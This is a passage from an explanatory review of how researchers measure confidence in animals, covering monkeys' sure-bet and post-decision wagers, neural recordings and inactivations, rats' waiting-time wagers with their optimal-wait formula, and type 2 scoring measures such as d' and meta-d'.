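The fitted criterion was a log odds of 0.59. If the logarithm is natural, this is a 64% chance of being correct, whereas the payoffs call for at least 80%. That would mean the monkeys gambled more often than was good for their intake, perhaps because they liked risk or overrated their chances. Their bets still separated better decisions from worse ones, but an experimenter who assumed a threshold of 80% would have overestimated their confidence when they refused the sure bet.

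Kiani and Shadlen regard this as a low-level explanation. An animal could learn by association how often a given firing rate and elapsed time lead to a reward, so they see no need to explain the bets by metacognition. They leave open whether the animal also has a feeling of certainty that draws on the same signals.

### A circuit that calculates no odds

Wei and Wang (2015), in *Confidence estimation as a stochastic process in a neurodynamical system*, question whether the brain needs to represent these odds. They simulated a circuit of 2,048 excitatory and 512 inhibitory cells, using a 2008 model of how the brain chooses and remembers a direction. Cells that favour similar directions excite one another, and all compete through shared inhibition. One group usually wins and keeps firing through the delay.

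In the simulation, the sure target excites a third group of cells. If the two direction groups are still firing at similar rates, the third group tends to become the most active and the network takes the sure bet. If one direction group is already firing much faster than the other, it suppresses the third group. Weak or brief motion more often leaves the two direction groups firing at similar rates, so the network takes more sure bets on hard trials. When it chooses a direction instead, one direction group is usually firing much faster, and the choice is more likely to be correct. The simulated cells also fire at intermediate rates before a sure bet. Competition among three groups of cells can therefore reproduce the main findings without a clock, a table of odds or a criterion.

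This is a serious objection to the claim that monkeys calculate probabilities, but a weaker one to the claim that their bets reflect confidence. In the network, the difference between the firing rates of the two direction groups predicts how likely the choice is to be correct, and Wei and Wang define choice confidence as a function of that difference. A circuit can evidently carry a usable estimate of that likelihood without being designed to. The network also matches the monkeys partly because Wei and Wang adjusted how quickly the input from the sure target faded until the frequency of sure bets was about right.

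In the accumulation model, the evidence stays fixed after the decision ends, so it shouldn't matter when the sure target appears. The network, however, keeps drifting towards one answer or the other during the delay before the target. When Wei and Wang moved the sure target from 575 to 925 milliseconds after the motion, the network took fewer sure bets, while its accuracy hardly changed. An experiment with a wide range of delays could test which model fits monkeys better.

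They also expect early evidence to dominate confidence in the network, but this is harder to test because late evidence also has no effect on a bounded accumulator once it reaches its bound.

Wrong choices provide a third test. When the network produces its choice and confidence together, its confidence in wrong choices falls as the motion gets stronger. Wei and Wang acknowledge that an experiment by Kiani and colleagues found the opposite, and call this a challenge to their model. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch's monkeys later showed the opposite pattern too, betting high on more of their errors when the motion was strong. These results count against the network in its present form, though a revised version might fit them.

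### Adding motion with an electrode

Recordings show that firing and bets are correlated, but not that one affects the other. In *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014) intervened at an earlier stage, in visual cortical areas MT and MST. Neurons there respond to motion in a preferred direction, and neighbouring neurons tend to prefer similar directions. On half of the trials, the researchers passed a weak current through an electrode at one of 63 sites while a monkey watched the dots. They still rewarded the monkey according to the real motion.

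Overall, the monkeys took the sure bet hardly more or less often when the current was on and, if anything, slightly less often. They should have taken it more often if the current had made them less sure of everything, which it could have done because it produces activity unlike anything that normal vision does.

The current changed which motion led to the most sure bets. Without the current, the monkeys took the sure bet most often when the motion was so ambiguous that they chose each direction about equally often. With the current, they chose the neurons' preferred direction more often, so their choices split evenly only when some real motion went the other way, and sure bets peaked at that same point. Sites where the current had a large effect on choices also had a large effect on bets (the correlation between the two shifts was 0.87). On average, the current acted like an extra 11% of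 dots moving in the preferred direction, with a little added noise.

To check that the monkeys could report lower confidence, Fetsch and colleagues applied ten times the usual current at eight sites. A current this strong activates neurons with many different preferred directions. The monkeys judged the motion less accurately and took the sure bet on 49% of trials, up from 45%. In another 42 sessions, the researchers added real motion to the display instead of applying current, and the choices and sure bets again shifted together.

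They also fitted the accumulation model to only the sure bets on the stimulated trials, using the same criterion and the same conversion from evidence to confidence as on the other trials. The fitted model predicted the directions the monkeys chose. This is strong evidence that choices and bets draw on the same signals from visual cortex. But it doesn't settle the dispute with Wei and Wang, because extra motion signals would also bias the competition in their network. They suggest simulating the experiment to find out how closely the network's bets would follow its choices.

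Fetsch and colleagues also argue that the monkeys cannot have been taking the sure bet after lapses of attention, because they were more accurate when they refused it. This doesn't seem to follow, since a monkey that noticed its lapses and took the sure bet on those trials would also be more accurate on the rest. A stronger argument is that the model predicts the size of the improvement without assuming any lapses.

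The researchers set the sure bet at 75% to 82% of the full reward for one monkey and 64% to 72% for the other, so that each would choose it about half the time on the weakest motion. Even animals with the same training may need different payoffs to produce the same betting bias.

*Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* describes a later test with the same kind of sure bet. The researchers used light to suppress MT neurons that carried a light-sensitive protein. This biased the two monkeys' choices and confidence, but only temporarily.

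### A bet after every choice

None of these experiments records the monkey's primary choice when it takes the sure bet. Middlebrooks and Sommer (2012), in *Neuronal Correlates of Metacognition in Primate Frontal Cortex*, had two monkeys choose first and then bet on every trial. A dim target flashed at one of four locations, and 17 to 67 milliseconds later white squares covered all four. The monkey looked where it thought the target had been. About a second later, it bet high or low by looking at one of two coloured targets, and only then learned whether its choice had been correct.

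| Choice and bet | Reward | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, high | 5 drops of water | 35% |
| Wrong, high | Nothing, and a 5-second time-out | 10% |
| Correct, low | 3 drops | 14% |
| Wrong, low | 2 drops | 41% |

If p is the probability that the monkey's choice is correct, a high bet earns 5p drops on average and a low bet earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The high bet therefore earns more when p is above 0.5. If the time-out is as bad as losing k drops, this threshold becomes (2 + k)/(4 + k), which is 0.6 when k is 1 and 0.67 when k is 2. With four locations, a pure guess is correct a quarter of the time, so confidence can range from 0.25 to 1, and the threshold falls well inside that range. A low bet also earns one more drop when the choice is correct, which gives an unsure monkey a reason to choose as well as it can.

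The monkeys bet high after 71% of their correct choices and 20% of their wrong ones. They earned about 3.0 drops per trial, compared with the 2.5 they would have earned by always betting low. Always betting high would have earned slightly less than 2.5 and brought a time-out on half the trials. Perfect betting would have earned 3.5, so the monkeys achieved about half of the possible gain over always betting low.

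The monkeys' bets depended on whether they had chosen correctly, not simply on how long the target had been visible. At the shortest delay before the white squares appeared, one monkey bet high after 68% of correct choices and 19% of wrong ones. At the longest delay, it was far more accurate but bet high at almost the same rates, 67% and 20%. The outcome of the previous trial didn't affect the monkeys' bets, though it did affect students' bets in the roulette experiments.

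Middlebrooks and Sommer had a recorded choice for every bet, so they could make a comparison that the sure-bet task does not permit. They took trials on which the monkey had made the same correct eye movement and tested whether any neurons fired differently before a high bet than before a low one, in the interval between the choice and the appearance of the betting targets.

None of 87 neurons in the frontal eye field, which helps direct gaze, showed a link between the choice and the bet. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, 4 of 112 did, about as many as expected by chance. In the supplementary eye field, a nearby area involved in monitoring eye movements and rewards, 20 of 133 did, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Neurons in all three areas distinguished correct from wrong choices, but only the supplementary eye field showed a clear link between the choice and the bet. The average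 difference there was small, at 23.6 against 21.3 spikes a second. The researchers sampled only the rear portion of the prefrontal cortex, so they may have missed relevant neurons elsewhere.

The supplementary eye field also responds to expected rewards, which could explain higher firing before high bets. Middlebrooks and Sommer reason that if the neurons signalled the expected reward, they should fire equally before all high bets. But they fired more before high bets when the choice was correct (23.6 spikes a second) than when it was wrong (21.4). This rules out a signal that merely indicates which bet is coming, but not a graded expectation of reward. Among high bets, confidence should on average be greater when the choice was correct, and a more confident monkey should expect more water. Separating confidence from expected reward would take an experiment that varied the size of the reward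 independently of how hard the choice was.

### Choice and stake in one movement

Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch had monkeys report both direction and stake with a single eye movement, and found that a parallel model of choice and confidence fitted the monkeys' behaviour better than a serial one. In the serial model, evidence accumulates until the direction is settled, and further evidence then settles the bet. In the parallel model, two accumulators race, one for each direction. The winner determines the choice and when it is made. Confidence depends on the loser's total and the elapsed time, and is low if the loser was close behind.

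Wrong choices distinguished the models most clearly. In the serial model, strong motion that continues after a wrong choice contradicts that choice, so confidence in errors should fall as motion gets stronger, but in the data it rose. For this part of the analysis, Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch had fitted the models to correct trials only, so the errors tested the models on data not used in the fitting.

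This result also qualifies Sanders's earlier prediction that stronger evidence should lower confidence in errors. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch think this drop in confidence appears when subjects have time to reconsider after choosing, but not when they must choose and bet together. A researcher who uses the drop to test whether a signal represents confidence therefore needs to know when the signal arises, or the test could reject a genuine measure of confidence.

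Recordings from 407 LIP neurons supported the parallel account. Firing began to predict the direction of the choice and the size of the bet at about the same time, roughly 200 milliseconds after the motion began. The researchers trained one statistical decoder to predict the direction and another to predict the bet. When the first decoder predicted the coming direction strongly, the second tended to predict a high bet, and during the decision this relation was closest when both predictions used activity from the same moment. In *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and confidence judgment*, the published version of the study, Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch (2025) argue that monkeys can use a single stream of evidence to choose a direction and a bet at the same time.

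Predictions of the bet peaked about 100 milliseconds after the eye movement, later than predictions of the direction. The monkeys may have kept evaluating the evidence after moving, or the late signal may reflect the reward they expected.

It is less clear that confidence comes from the losing side of the race. If the winner always finishes at the same level, its final activity should reveal little about accuracy, and the loser's should reveal more. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found the reverse in recordings from monkeys that chose a direction without betting. They estimated the chance of success from the activity of neurons on the winning side just before the eye movement. When they compared a correct choice with a wrong one, the estimate was higher for the correct choice in 72% of pairs.

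Differences between neurons seem to explain this. Average firing on the winning side reached a standard level, but some neurons fired more after strong motion and others fired more after long decisions. Together they carried information about both evidence and time, the two variables in Kiani and Shadlen's model.

Monkeys can therefore begin to form confidence while they are still choosing, even if they revise it later. The signal in the supplementary eye field fits this timing, because it appeared about 200 milliseconds after the target, before the monkeys had reported their choice. In *A single evidence accumulation process informs perceptual choices and subsequent confidence reports*, Grogan, Vermeylen and colleagues (2026) argue that when people rate their confidence after choosing, the same accumulation of evidence continues past the choice, so the later report need not involve a separate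 process.

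## Waiting time as a bet in rats

Rats can make the time wager described earlier, staking how long they will wait for a reward. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) trained ten thirsty rats to bet this way, which took six to eight weeks.

A rat started each trial by putting its snout into a central port. A fraction of a second later, the port released a mixture of two odours, mirror-image forms of the same chemical. The rat sniffed for up to 0.7 seconds, then moved to a port on the left if odour A seemed stronger or on the right if odour B did. An 80:20 mixture was easy to sort and a 56:44 mixture was hard. For a 50:50 mixture, the researchers picked the correct side at random. The rat then had to keep its snout in the chosen port. After a correct choice, a drop of water arrived between 0.5 and 8 seconds later.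 After a wrong one, no water came and no signal marked the mistake. The rat could give up at any time and start another trial.

The delays followed an exponential distribution, averaging about 1.5 seconds after the first half second, so if water was coming, it was as likely to arrive in the next instant after a long wait as after a short one. If water had always come after two seconds, any rat with a reason to stay would have left just after two seconds, and its waiting time would not have reflected its confidence.

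Because water ends the wait, Lak and colleagues could time full waits only after errors and on the 10% to 15% of correct trials where they withheld the water, which they never did twice in a row. Using the correct trials on which a rat left before the water came would have biased the measurements toward short waits.

Waits after correct choices are therefore scarce. A rat that completes 400 trials and gets 75% of them right gives 100 waits after errors but only 30 to 45 after correct choices. Accuracy calculated from these waits alone would be 23% to 31%. Lak and colleagues corrected for this by using the correct trials with withheld rewards to represent all correct trials with the same mixture.

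### When to give up

Each second without water makes it less likely that the choice was correct. Let p be the rat's confidence when it enters the port and T the average delay. If the choice was correct, the chance that the water still hasn't come after t seconds is e^(−t/T). If it was wrong, the chance is 1. The odds of being correct therefore shrink by a factor of e^(−t/T). Writing b for the rat's belief after t seconds, and logit(x) for the natural logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x),

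logit(b) = logit(p) − t/T

Now suppose the reward is worth R, and the rat could earn k per second on average by leaving and doing other trials. If the choice was correct, the water has a chance of 1/T per second of arriving. Staying therefore earns bR/T per second, which falls as b falls. The rat should leave when this equals k, or when b has dropped to

q = kT/R

Putting q in place of b in the first equation gives the best waiting time:

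t = T [logit(p) − logit(q)]

If T is 1.5 seconds and q is 0.2, the rat could earn one reward every 7.5 seconds elsewhere. It should wait 5.4 seconds when p is 0.9 and 2.7 seconds when p is 0.6. A belief that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.77 after 1.5 seconds, 0.55 after 3 seconds and 0.2 after 5.4 seconds. Even a rat that is guessing should wait 2.1 seconds, because a guess between two ports is right half the time. The rat should leave at once only if p is below q.

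Lak and colleagues derive the same waiting time, with the reward set to one unit, by calculating how much reward the rat should expect in the next instant if none has come so far. In principle, an experimenter who knows T and q can also use the formula to convert a wait into a probability, because each extra T seconds of waiting implies odds 2.7 times as high.

The formula omits the initial half second and the 8-second limit. It also treats p as the chance of getting water, although the experimenters withheld water on some correct trials. If they withhold it on one correct trial in eight, a rat that is 90% sure has only a 79% chance of water and should leave after 4.0 seconds. A completely certain rat should leave after 5.0 seconds, but under the uncorrected formula it should wait forever. Lak and colleagues acknowledge that withheld rewards keep waits finite, but their equation doesn't include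 the correction.

Rats also judge time imprecisely, and their errors grow with the interval. In line with earlier research on timing, Lak and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 30% of the elapsed time, which is 1.6 seconds for the 5.4-second wait. A wait one standard deviation shorter would convert to a confidence of 0.75, and one standard deviation longer to 0.96. A single wait therefore gives only a rough estimate of confidence, although an average over many trials can be precise.

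### How closely rats follow the formula

Lak and colleagues fitted the model to each rat in two steps. They first used the rat's choices to estimate the noise in its perception of the odours, which had a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points of the mixture. With this much noise, a simulated rat sorts an 80:20 mixture correctly about 95% of the time and a 60:40 mixture about 71% of the time. Its confidence on each trial depends on how far the perceived mixture is from 50:50. The researchers then adjusted k until the simulated waits had the same overall distribution as the real ones. Neither step used the relation between waiting time and accuracy, so that relation was a fair test of the model.

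The rats passed this test. On mixtures of intermediate difficulty, all ten were more accurate when they waited a long time than when they gave up sooner. Across all mixtures, accuracy rose with waiting time from chance to nearly perfect. On easier mixtures, the rats waited longer after correct choices and gave up sooner after errors, as Sanders's definition of confidence predicts.

This is good evidence that ranking the rats' decisions by waiting time roughly ranks them by confidence. The model's exact probabilities are less certain. When the perceived mixture is one standard deviation from 50:50, the model assigns a confidence of 84%, which would be right if the rats met every possible proportion equally often. But they met only seven, and if those were equally common, the true chance of being correct would be about 73%.

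People can say how confident they are, so researchers can compare their waiting times with their stated confidence. Sanders gave people a time-investment task with streams of clicks and found that the time they invested correlated strongly with the confidence they stated afterwards. Rats invested their time more conservatively than people did.

### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

In 2008 Kepecs and colleagues recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps evaluate expected outcomes, in rats that were sorting odour mixtures. The firing of many single neurons matched what models of confidence predicted. They concluded that this firing could not readily be explained by the rats learning how often each mixture led to water, because a neuron that reflected only this learning should fire equally after correct and wrong choices about the same mixture.

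They also delayed the reward and found that rats were more willing to wait when the model estimated higher confidence. As Lak and colleagues describe that earlier task, a rat could abandon a trial and restart, and the researchers scored only whether it stayed or left. The 2014 version measured how long the rats waited, which made the bet graded instead of binary.

Recordings could not show whether rats need these neurons to bet. Lak and colleagues therefore implanted thin tubes in nine rats and injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. The tubes reached the intended part of the orbitofrontal cortex in four rats. Those four received muscimol on some days and salt water or no injection on others, and completed 11,106 trials with the drug and 24,032 without it.

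Silencing the region did not change how accurately the rats sorted the odours. The group's average wait also stayed the same, though it changed in one of the four rats. But the rats waited less after correct choices and longer after errors than they did without silencing, so waiting time became a poorer guide to whether they had chosen correctly. In the terms of this method, type 2 sensitivity fell while betting bias stayed about the same.

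The five rats with misplaced tubes served as a comparison. In three of them, the tubes lay outside the target region, and the drug affected neither choices nor waits. In the other two, the tubes reached both the orbitofrontal cortex and the piriform cortex, which processes smell, and the drug made the rats worse at sorting the odours. The main result rests on only four animals, but the effect on waiting appeared in all four.

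A general loss of interest in the water would have shortened all the waits, so it cannot explain why waits after errors grew longer. Noisier timing doesn't explain the result either, because it would have spread the waits out without bringing the averages for correct and wrong choices closer together. Those averages would converge if a rat sometimes ignored its confidence and waited for a habitual time. The experiment therefore shows that rats need this region to fit their waits to their confidence, but it does not show where the confidence comes from. Lak and colleagues think other areas probably compute confidence together with the choice and pass it on.

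A graded wait has an advantage here over an opt-out because a researcher can check separately whether the average wait has changed and whether waits still follow accuracy. Lak and colleagues compare their result with that of Komura and colleagues, who inactivated the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, in monkeys. The monkeys opted out more often but judged the stimuli as well as before. The extra opt-outs might mean that they had become less confident, less attentive or less willing to take risks.

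### A signal shared across the senses

If orbitofrontal neurons represent confidence itself, their firing shouldn't depend on which sense supplied the evidence. Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Behavior- And Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex* with rats that judged either odours or sounds. Single neurons carried a confidence signal for both kinds of decision, and their activity predicted how long the rats would wait on each trial.

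That makes it hard to explain the signal as a response to particular smells. It doesn't separate confidence from expected reward, because both tasks gave water as the reward, so a neuron that signalled the chance of getting water would also respond in both.

The neurons also predicted how rats changed their choices from one trial to the next. Lak, Hueske and colleagues explain this effect in *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low*. A rat that earned water by sorting a hard mixture correctly was more likely to choose the same side again if the next mixture was also hard. Success on an easy mixture had little effect. The researchers ruled out a slow drift towards one side by subtracting the bias already present on the trial before the reward, and they found the same pattern in six data sets from mice, rats and people. Their explanation is that a reward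 is more surprising when confidence is low, so the animal learns more from it. A more confident rat therefore waits longer for a reward but learns less from it. Because the neurons predict both effects, they are probably doing more than preparing the rat to leave.

According to a project summary from the German research funder DFG, many inhibitory neurons that contain the protein parvalbumin became active just as rats gave up waiting. In *Neural and behavioral correlates of decision confidence*, Costa (2014) found that some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, a reward-related area beneath the cortex, had activity related to confidence and waiting time.

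The orbitofrontal cortex may have a broader role in timing actions under uncertainty. Marmur, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity*, had 15 mice listen to a stream of beeps and silences. The mice earned water if they licked after the beep had become continuous, but licking too early brought a seven-second time-out. A 0.6-second beep was a reliable sign of this change when beeps were rare, but it often occurred by chance when they were common, and the mice then waited longer before licking. Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex weakened this adjustment.

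The mouse waits before making its primary choice, so the wait is not a time wager. It waits longer when it needs more evidence, whereas a rat that has already chosen an odour port waits longer when it is more confident. But both tasks require the animal to fit its timing to something it must infer. Losing that ability could produce Lak, Costa and colleagues' result without any specific loss of confidence.

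### Impatience and insensitivity

A rat may wait longer because it is more confident or because it is more patient. The formula shows how to tell these apart in the data. Impatience acts like a higher q, since the animal loses more by waiting. If q rises from 0.2 to 0.3, every wait becomes 0.8 seconds shorter, whatever the rat's confidence. An animal that has lost access to its confidence would wait about as long after doubtful choices as after safe ones.

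In *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, Stolyarova, Rakhshan and colleagues (2019) produced something close to each pattern by inhibiting different parts of the brain. Their rats looked at a patch of stripes hidden in visual noise and touched one side of a screen for horizontal stripes and the other for vertical. The rats could then wait for a reward or start a new trial. Only 70% of correct choices were rewarded, so the researchers could measure a full waiting time on many more correct trials than in the odour task. They had given some neurons an artificial receptor, which let them inhibit those neurons with a drug before certain sessions.

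Without the drug, the rats waited almost 5 seconds longer after correct choices than after errors. Waiting time was also a better guide to accuracy than response time. It differed by 30% to 50% between correct and wrong choices, while response time differed by only 1% to 5%.

Inhibiting the basolateral amygdala, which is involved in learning about rewards, shortened the average wait by 4.6 seconds. The reduction didn't depend reliably on how clear the stripes were, which is consistent with the rats having become less patient. Inhibiting the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal area, lengthened the average wait by 3.5 seconds but made waits less sensitive to the clarity of the stripes. In control sessions, each of the two steps up in clarity added about 1.9 seconds to the wait. Inhibition reduced this increase by about 2.2 seconds per step, enough to eliminate it. Waits after the faintest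 stripes lengthened most, as if the rats no longer treated those choices as doubtful. Neither treatment changed accuracy or response time.

The cingulate result resembles the one from the orbitofrontal cortex, except that the rats in the cingulate study waited longer overall, while Lak, Costa and colleagues' rats kept the same average wait. The formula contains only the difference between logit(p) and logit(q), so raising the log odds of being correct by the same amount on every trial has the same effect as lowering logit(q). We therefore cannot tell from waiting times alone whether an animal that waits a long time is patient or overconfident.

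Another reason for caution is that after errors, these rats waited longer when the stripes were clearer, whereas the odour-sorting rats had waited less after errors on easier mixtures. The rats in the visual task had to remember an arbitrary rule linking each orientation to a side, and they may sometimes have seen the stripes well but misapplied the rule, which would have made them confident in a wrong choice. Even with the clearest stripes, they were wrong about a fifth of the time. Alternatively, the waits may partly have reflected how clear the picture looked. An experimenter can reduce this ambiguity by training the animals until they make almost no errors on the easiest stimuli.

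### Motivation and beliefs about delay

According to the formula, thirst does not necessarily make a rat wait longer. If thirst doubles the value of every drop, it doubles both R and k, and q stays the same. Thirst does matter when the rat can gain something other than water by leaving, such as rest. A rat that has drunk its fill gains relatively more from rest and should give up sooner.

Changes of this kind should make waiting times drift over a session. Lak and colleagues found no such drift in their ten rats. They also divided each wait by the average for its session before combining sessions, which removed differences between days.

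Shorter swings in alertness are harder to rule out. A drowsy rat might sniff carelessly and also give up early, so long waits would go with correct choices even if the rat had no information about each decision. If drowsiness lasted for several trials, short waits would cluster together. Five of the ten rats did wait longer after a trial with a long wait, and seven waited longer after a correct trial, but neither effect was significant for the group. Waits depended on confidence to the same extent after long and short waits, which is evidence against drowsiness over several trials as the main explanation, but doesn't exclude lapses confined to a single trial.

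Beliefs about the delay affect waits differently, because T multiplies the whole formula. Suppose a rat believes that water takes 3 seconds on average when it really takes 1.5. If k and R stay the same, q doubles to 0.4. The rat will wait 7.8 seconds when its confidence is 0.9 and 2.4 seconds when it is 0.6. The gap between these waits is twice as large as it would be with an accurate belief, so a comparison in seconds would make the rat look twice as sensitive to its confidence. The mistaken belief doesn't change the order of the rat's waits, so it is safer to analyse each animal separately and use a score based on order.

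The table shows how these influences change the best waiting time, in seconds.

| Situation | Confidence 0.6 | Confidence 0.75 | Confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1.5 seconds, q = 0.2 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Less patient: q = 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Reward twice as large on this trial: q = 0.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Believes T = 3 seconds: q = 0.4 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Water withheld on one correct trial in eight | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

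Experiments with mice confirm that the pattern of delays affects waiting time even without a difficult choice. Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2020), in *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting*, trained mice to wait for food that came on 75% of trials. When the delay was always 6 seconds, one group of five mice waited an average of 10.7 seconds before giving up on trials without food. When the delay was 2, 6 or 10 seconds, they waited an average of 13.8 seconds, although the average delay was the same.

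When light was used to release serotonin in the orbitofrontal cortex, these waits grew by 12% with the fixed delay and 21% with the most variable one. Miyazaki and colleagues model the serotonin as raising the mouse's initial estimate of the chance of food. In a time wager, the same change would look like higher confidence in every choice. Experimenters testing a drug or a brain area should therefore keep the delays constant and check whether the treatment changes waiting when the animal has no difficult decision to make.

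### Waiting for any likely reward

Animals wait longer for likely rewards even when they have made no judgement that could be right or wrong. Lavan, McDonald and colleagues (2011), in *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm*, gave four rats a choice between two drinking spouts, one that gave a reward on 70% of visits and one that did so on 30%. On unrewarded visits, the rats stayed 0.17 seconds longer on average at the better spout. When the researchers swapped the probabilities, the rats began waiting longer at the newly better spout during the first session, before they started choosing it more often. *Temporal dynamics of choice behavior in rats and humans* reports that people, too, keep responding for longer after choosing the option with the higher chance of reward.

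Lavan and colleagues' rats also tended to wait too long. The reward never came later than 0.6 seconds after the first lick, yet the rats were still waiting at that point on more than 90% of unrewarded visits. Waiting times can therefore rise with the chance of reward even if they are not close to the best length.

Lak, Costa and colleagues' rats waited longer after correct choices than after errors on the same mixture, so they were not simply relying on how often each mixture led to a reward. The 50:50 mixture provides a further check, because the researchers chose its correct side at random. Waits on it should be equally long after correct and wrong choices. If they differ, the rats may be picking up an unintended cue, such as a sound from the water valve.

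How long a rat waits also depends on the size of the reward. *Distinct value computations support rapid sequential decisions* describes 291 rats that heard a tone indicating how much water was on offer, from 5 to 80 microlitres, while a light marked the port where it might arrive. The rats had no difficult choice to make, but their waits still varied with the amount of water on offer and with how much the current block of trials tended to offer. The formula predicts both effects, since larger rewards lower q and richer alternatives raise it.

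Costa offered more water on one side during blocks of trials to separate confidence from expected reward. The rats chose that side more often and were more accurate when they chose the other side, but they waited equally long for large and small rewards. At first sight, this suggests that waiting time depends on confidence and not on reward size.

The shift in choices complicates this reading. A rat that favours the richer side will go there on weaker evidence, so its confidence in those choices should be lower on average. Lower confidence shortens the wait while the larger reward lengthens it, and the two effects could cancel out. Costa's explanation is similar: a reward-biased estimate of confidence and an unbiased one affect the wait in opposite directions. A better test would compare waits for large and small rewards after choices with the same estimated confidence. Experimenters could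 also reveal the size of the reward only after the rat has chosen, so that it cannot influence the choice.

Neural recordings can also help separate confidence from value. *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision* describes rats performing a task that combined perceptual and value-based decisions. Their orbitofrontal neurons fell into groups with distinct firing patterns, one of which corresponded to confidence. Neurons that project from this region to the striatum instead carried a sustained signal of the choice's overall value.

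## Scoring the bets

When the experimenter can see both the choice and the bet, every trial falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the choice was correct and whether the bet was high. Psychologists name these groups by treating a correct choice as the signal to be detected and a high bet as the answer "yes".

| Primary choice | High bet | Low bet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Type 2 hit | Type 2 miss |
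| Wrong | Type 2 false alarm | Type 2 correct rejection |

"Type 2" marks these as judgements about one's own choices, while "type 1" judgements are about the dots or odours themselves. The type 2 hit rate is the share of correct choices that received a high bet, and the type 2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong choices that did. The simplest measure of type 2 sensitivity puts these rates into the formula for d':

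type 2 d' = z(type 2 hit rate) − z(type 2 false-alarm rate)

Fleming and Dolan measure betting bias by averaging the same two z-values and reversing the sign, so a subject who is reluctant to bet high gets a positive number. They also add half a trial to every cell of the table, because a subject who never bet high after an error would otherwise have infinite sensitivity.

Suppose two subjects each make 140 correct choices and 60 errors, but one bets more boldly than the other.

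| | Bold subject | Cautious subject |
|---|---|---|
| High bets on the 140 correct choices | 98 | 56 |
| High bets on the 60 errors | 18 | 6 |
| Type 2 hit rate | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Type 2 false-alarm rate | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Type 2 d' | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Betting bias | 0 | 0.77 |

One subject bets high on 70% of its correct choices and the other, more cautious subject on 40%, but the cautious subject also bets high on far fewer errors. By type 2 d', their bets separate correct choices from errors about equally well. Comparing only the 70% and 40% could make the cautious subject seem to know much less about its own accuracy, when the difference could come entirely from something like loss aversion.

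Counting advantageous wagers (high bets on correct choices and low bets on wrong ones) doesn't solve the problem, because the bold subject makes 140 in 200 trials and the cautious subject only 110. *Paradoxical Interaction* uses this count for some analyses because, unlike d', it gives each trial a value, but only after checking that the overall readiness to bet high had not changed. The ordinary correlation between accuracy and bets has the same weakness, at 0.37 for the bold subject and 0.30 for the cautious one.

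### What else moves the score

Type 2 d' changes with betting bias even when the subject's information doesn't. Its z formula assumes two bell curves of equal width. That is often reasonable for leftward and rightward motion, but the evidence behind correct choices is a bell curve with one end cut off at the criterion, and the evidence behind errors is only the tail of a curve. An ideal observer that is right 70% of the time has a type 2 d' of 0.50 if it bets high on 83% of trials, and 0.74 if it bets high on only 19%.

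In 2001 Kunimoto and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind, a', which they took to be free of bias. In *Evaluation of a 'bias-free' measure of awareness*, Evans and Azzopardi calculated that a' could shift with the proportion of high-confidence answers. They then ran an experiment that let people give each rating as often as they liked, and a' varied with bias in every participant.

Success on the primary task matters even more. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives the extreme case of a subject who performs at chance, whose correct choices are lucky guesses that nothing could distinguish from errors. More generally, better evidence about the dots is also better evidence about whether the choice was right. With a betting threshold of two thirds, an ideal observer's type 2 d' is 0.60 when its d' on the primary task is 1 and 1.04 when that d' is 2, though it uses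 its evidence perfectly in both cases. A patient who does worse than a healthy person on the primary task should therefore be expected to bet less accurately too.

Subjects can get better at a task without getting better at betting on their answers. In *Paradoxical Interaction*, people identified faint pictures as faces or houses and then bet 5 or 20 cents. When their gaze was less steady, they identified the pictures better, but their bets separated correct answers from errors less well. A change in task performance can't explain this, because it would have moved both scores the same way. However, only seven people contributed eye-tracking data. One of Middlebrooks and Sommer's monkeys showed a milder version of the effect. It was far more accurate at the longest delay than at the shortest, yet its type 2 d' was 1.28 at the longest and 1.35 at the shortest. An ideal observer would have scored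 higher at the longest delay.

Mixing easy and hard trials causes another distortion. A subject might be right on 95% of easy trials and 55% of hard ones, and bet high on every easy trial and low on every hard one. If the two kinds are equally common, 63% of its correct choices and 10% of its errors receive high bets, which gives a type 2 d' of 1.62. Yet within each difficulty level, it bets the same on correct choices as on errors. An experimenter should either hold difficulty constant or score each level separately.

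### Meta-d'

Maniscalco and Lau devised meta-d' to take task performance into account. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need to bet as well as the subject did. The calculation assumes that the evidence for each of the two possible answers follows a bell curve of the same width. Under this assumption, d' and the type 1 criterion determine every pair of type 2 hit and false-alarm rates that an ideal observer could produce by moving its betting threshold. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for these pairs gives a curve. Curves for different values of d' don't overlap, so one observed pair of rates is enough to identify a curve, whose d' is the subject's meta-d'.

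Meta-d' and d' have the same units, so researchers can divide meta-d' by d'. A ratio of 1 means the bets are as good as an ideal observer could make with the evidence behind the choice. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of that evidence is lost by the time of the confidence judgement. The ratio becomes erratic when d' is close to zero, so they suggest taking its logarithm or using meta-d' minus d' instead.

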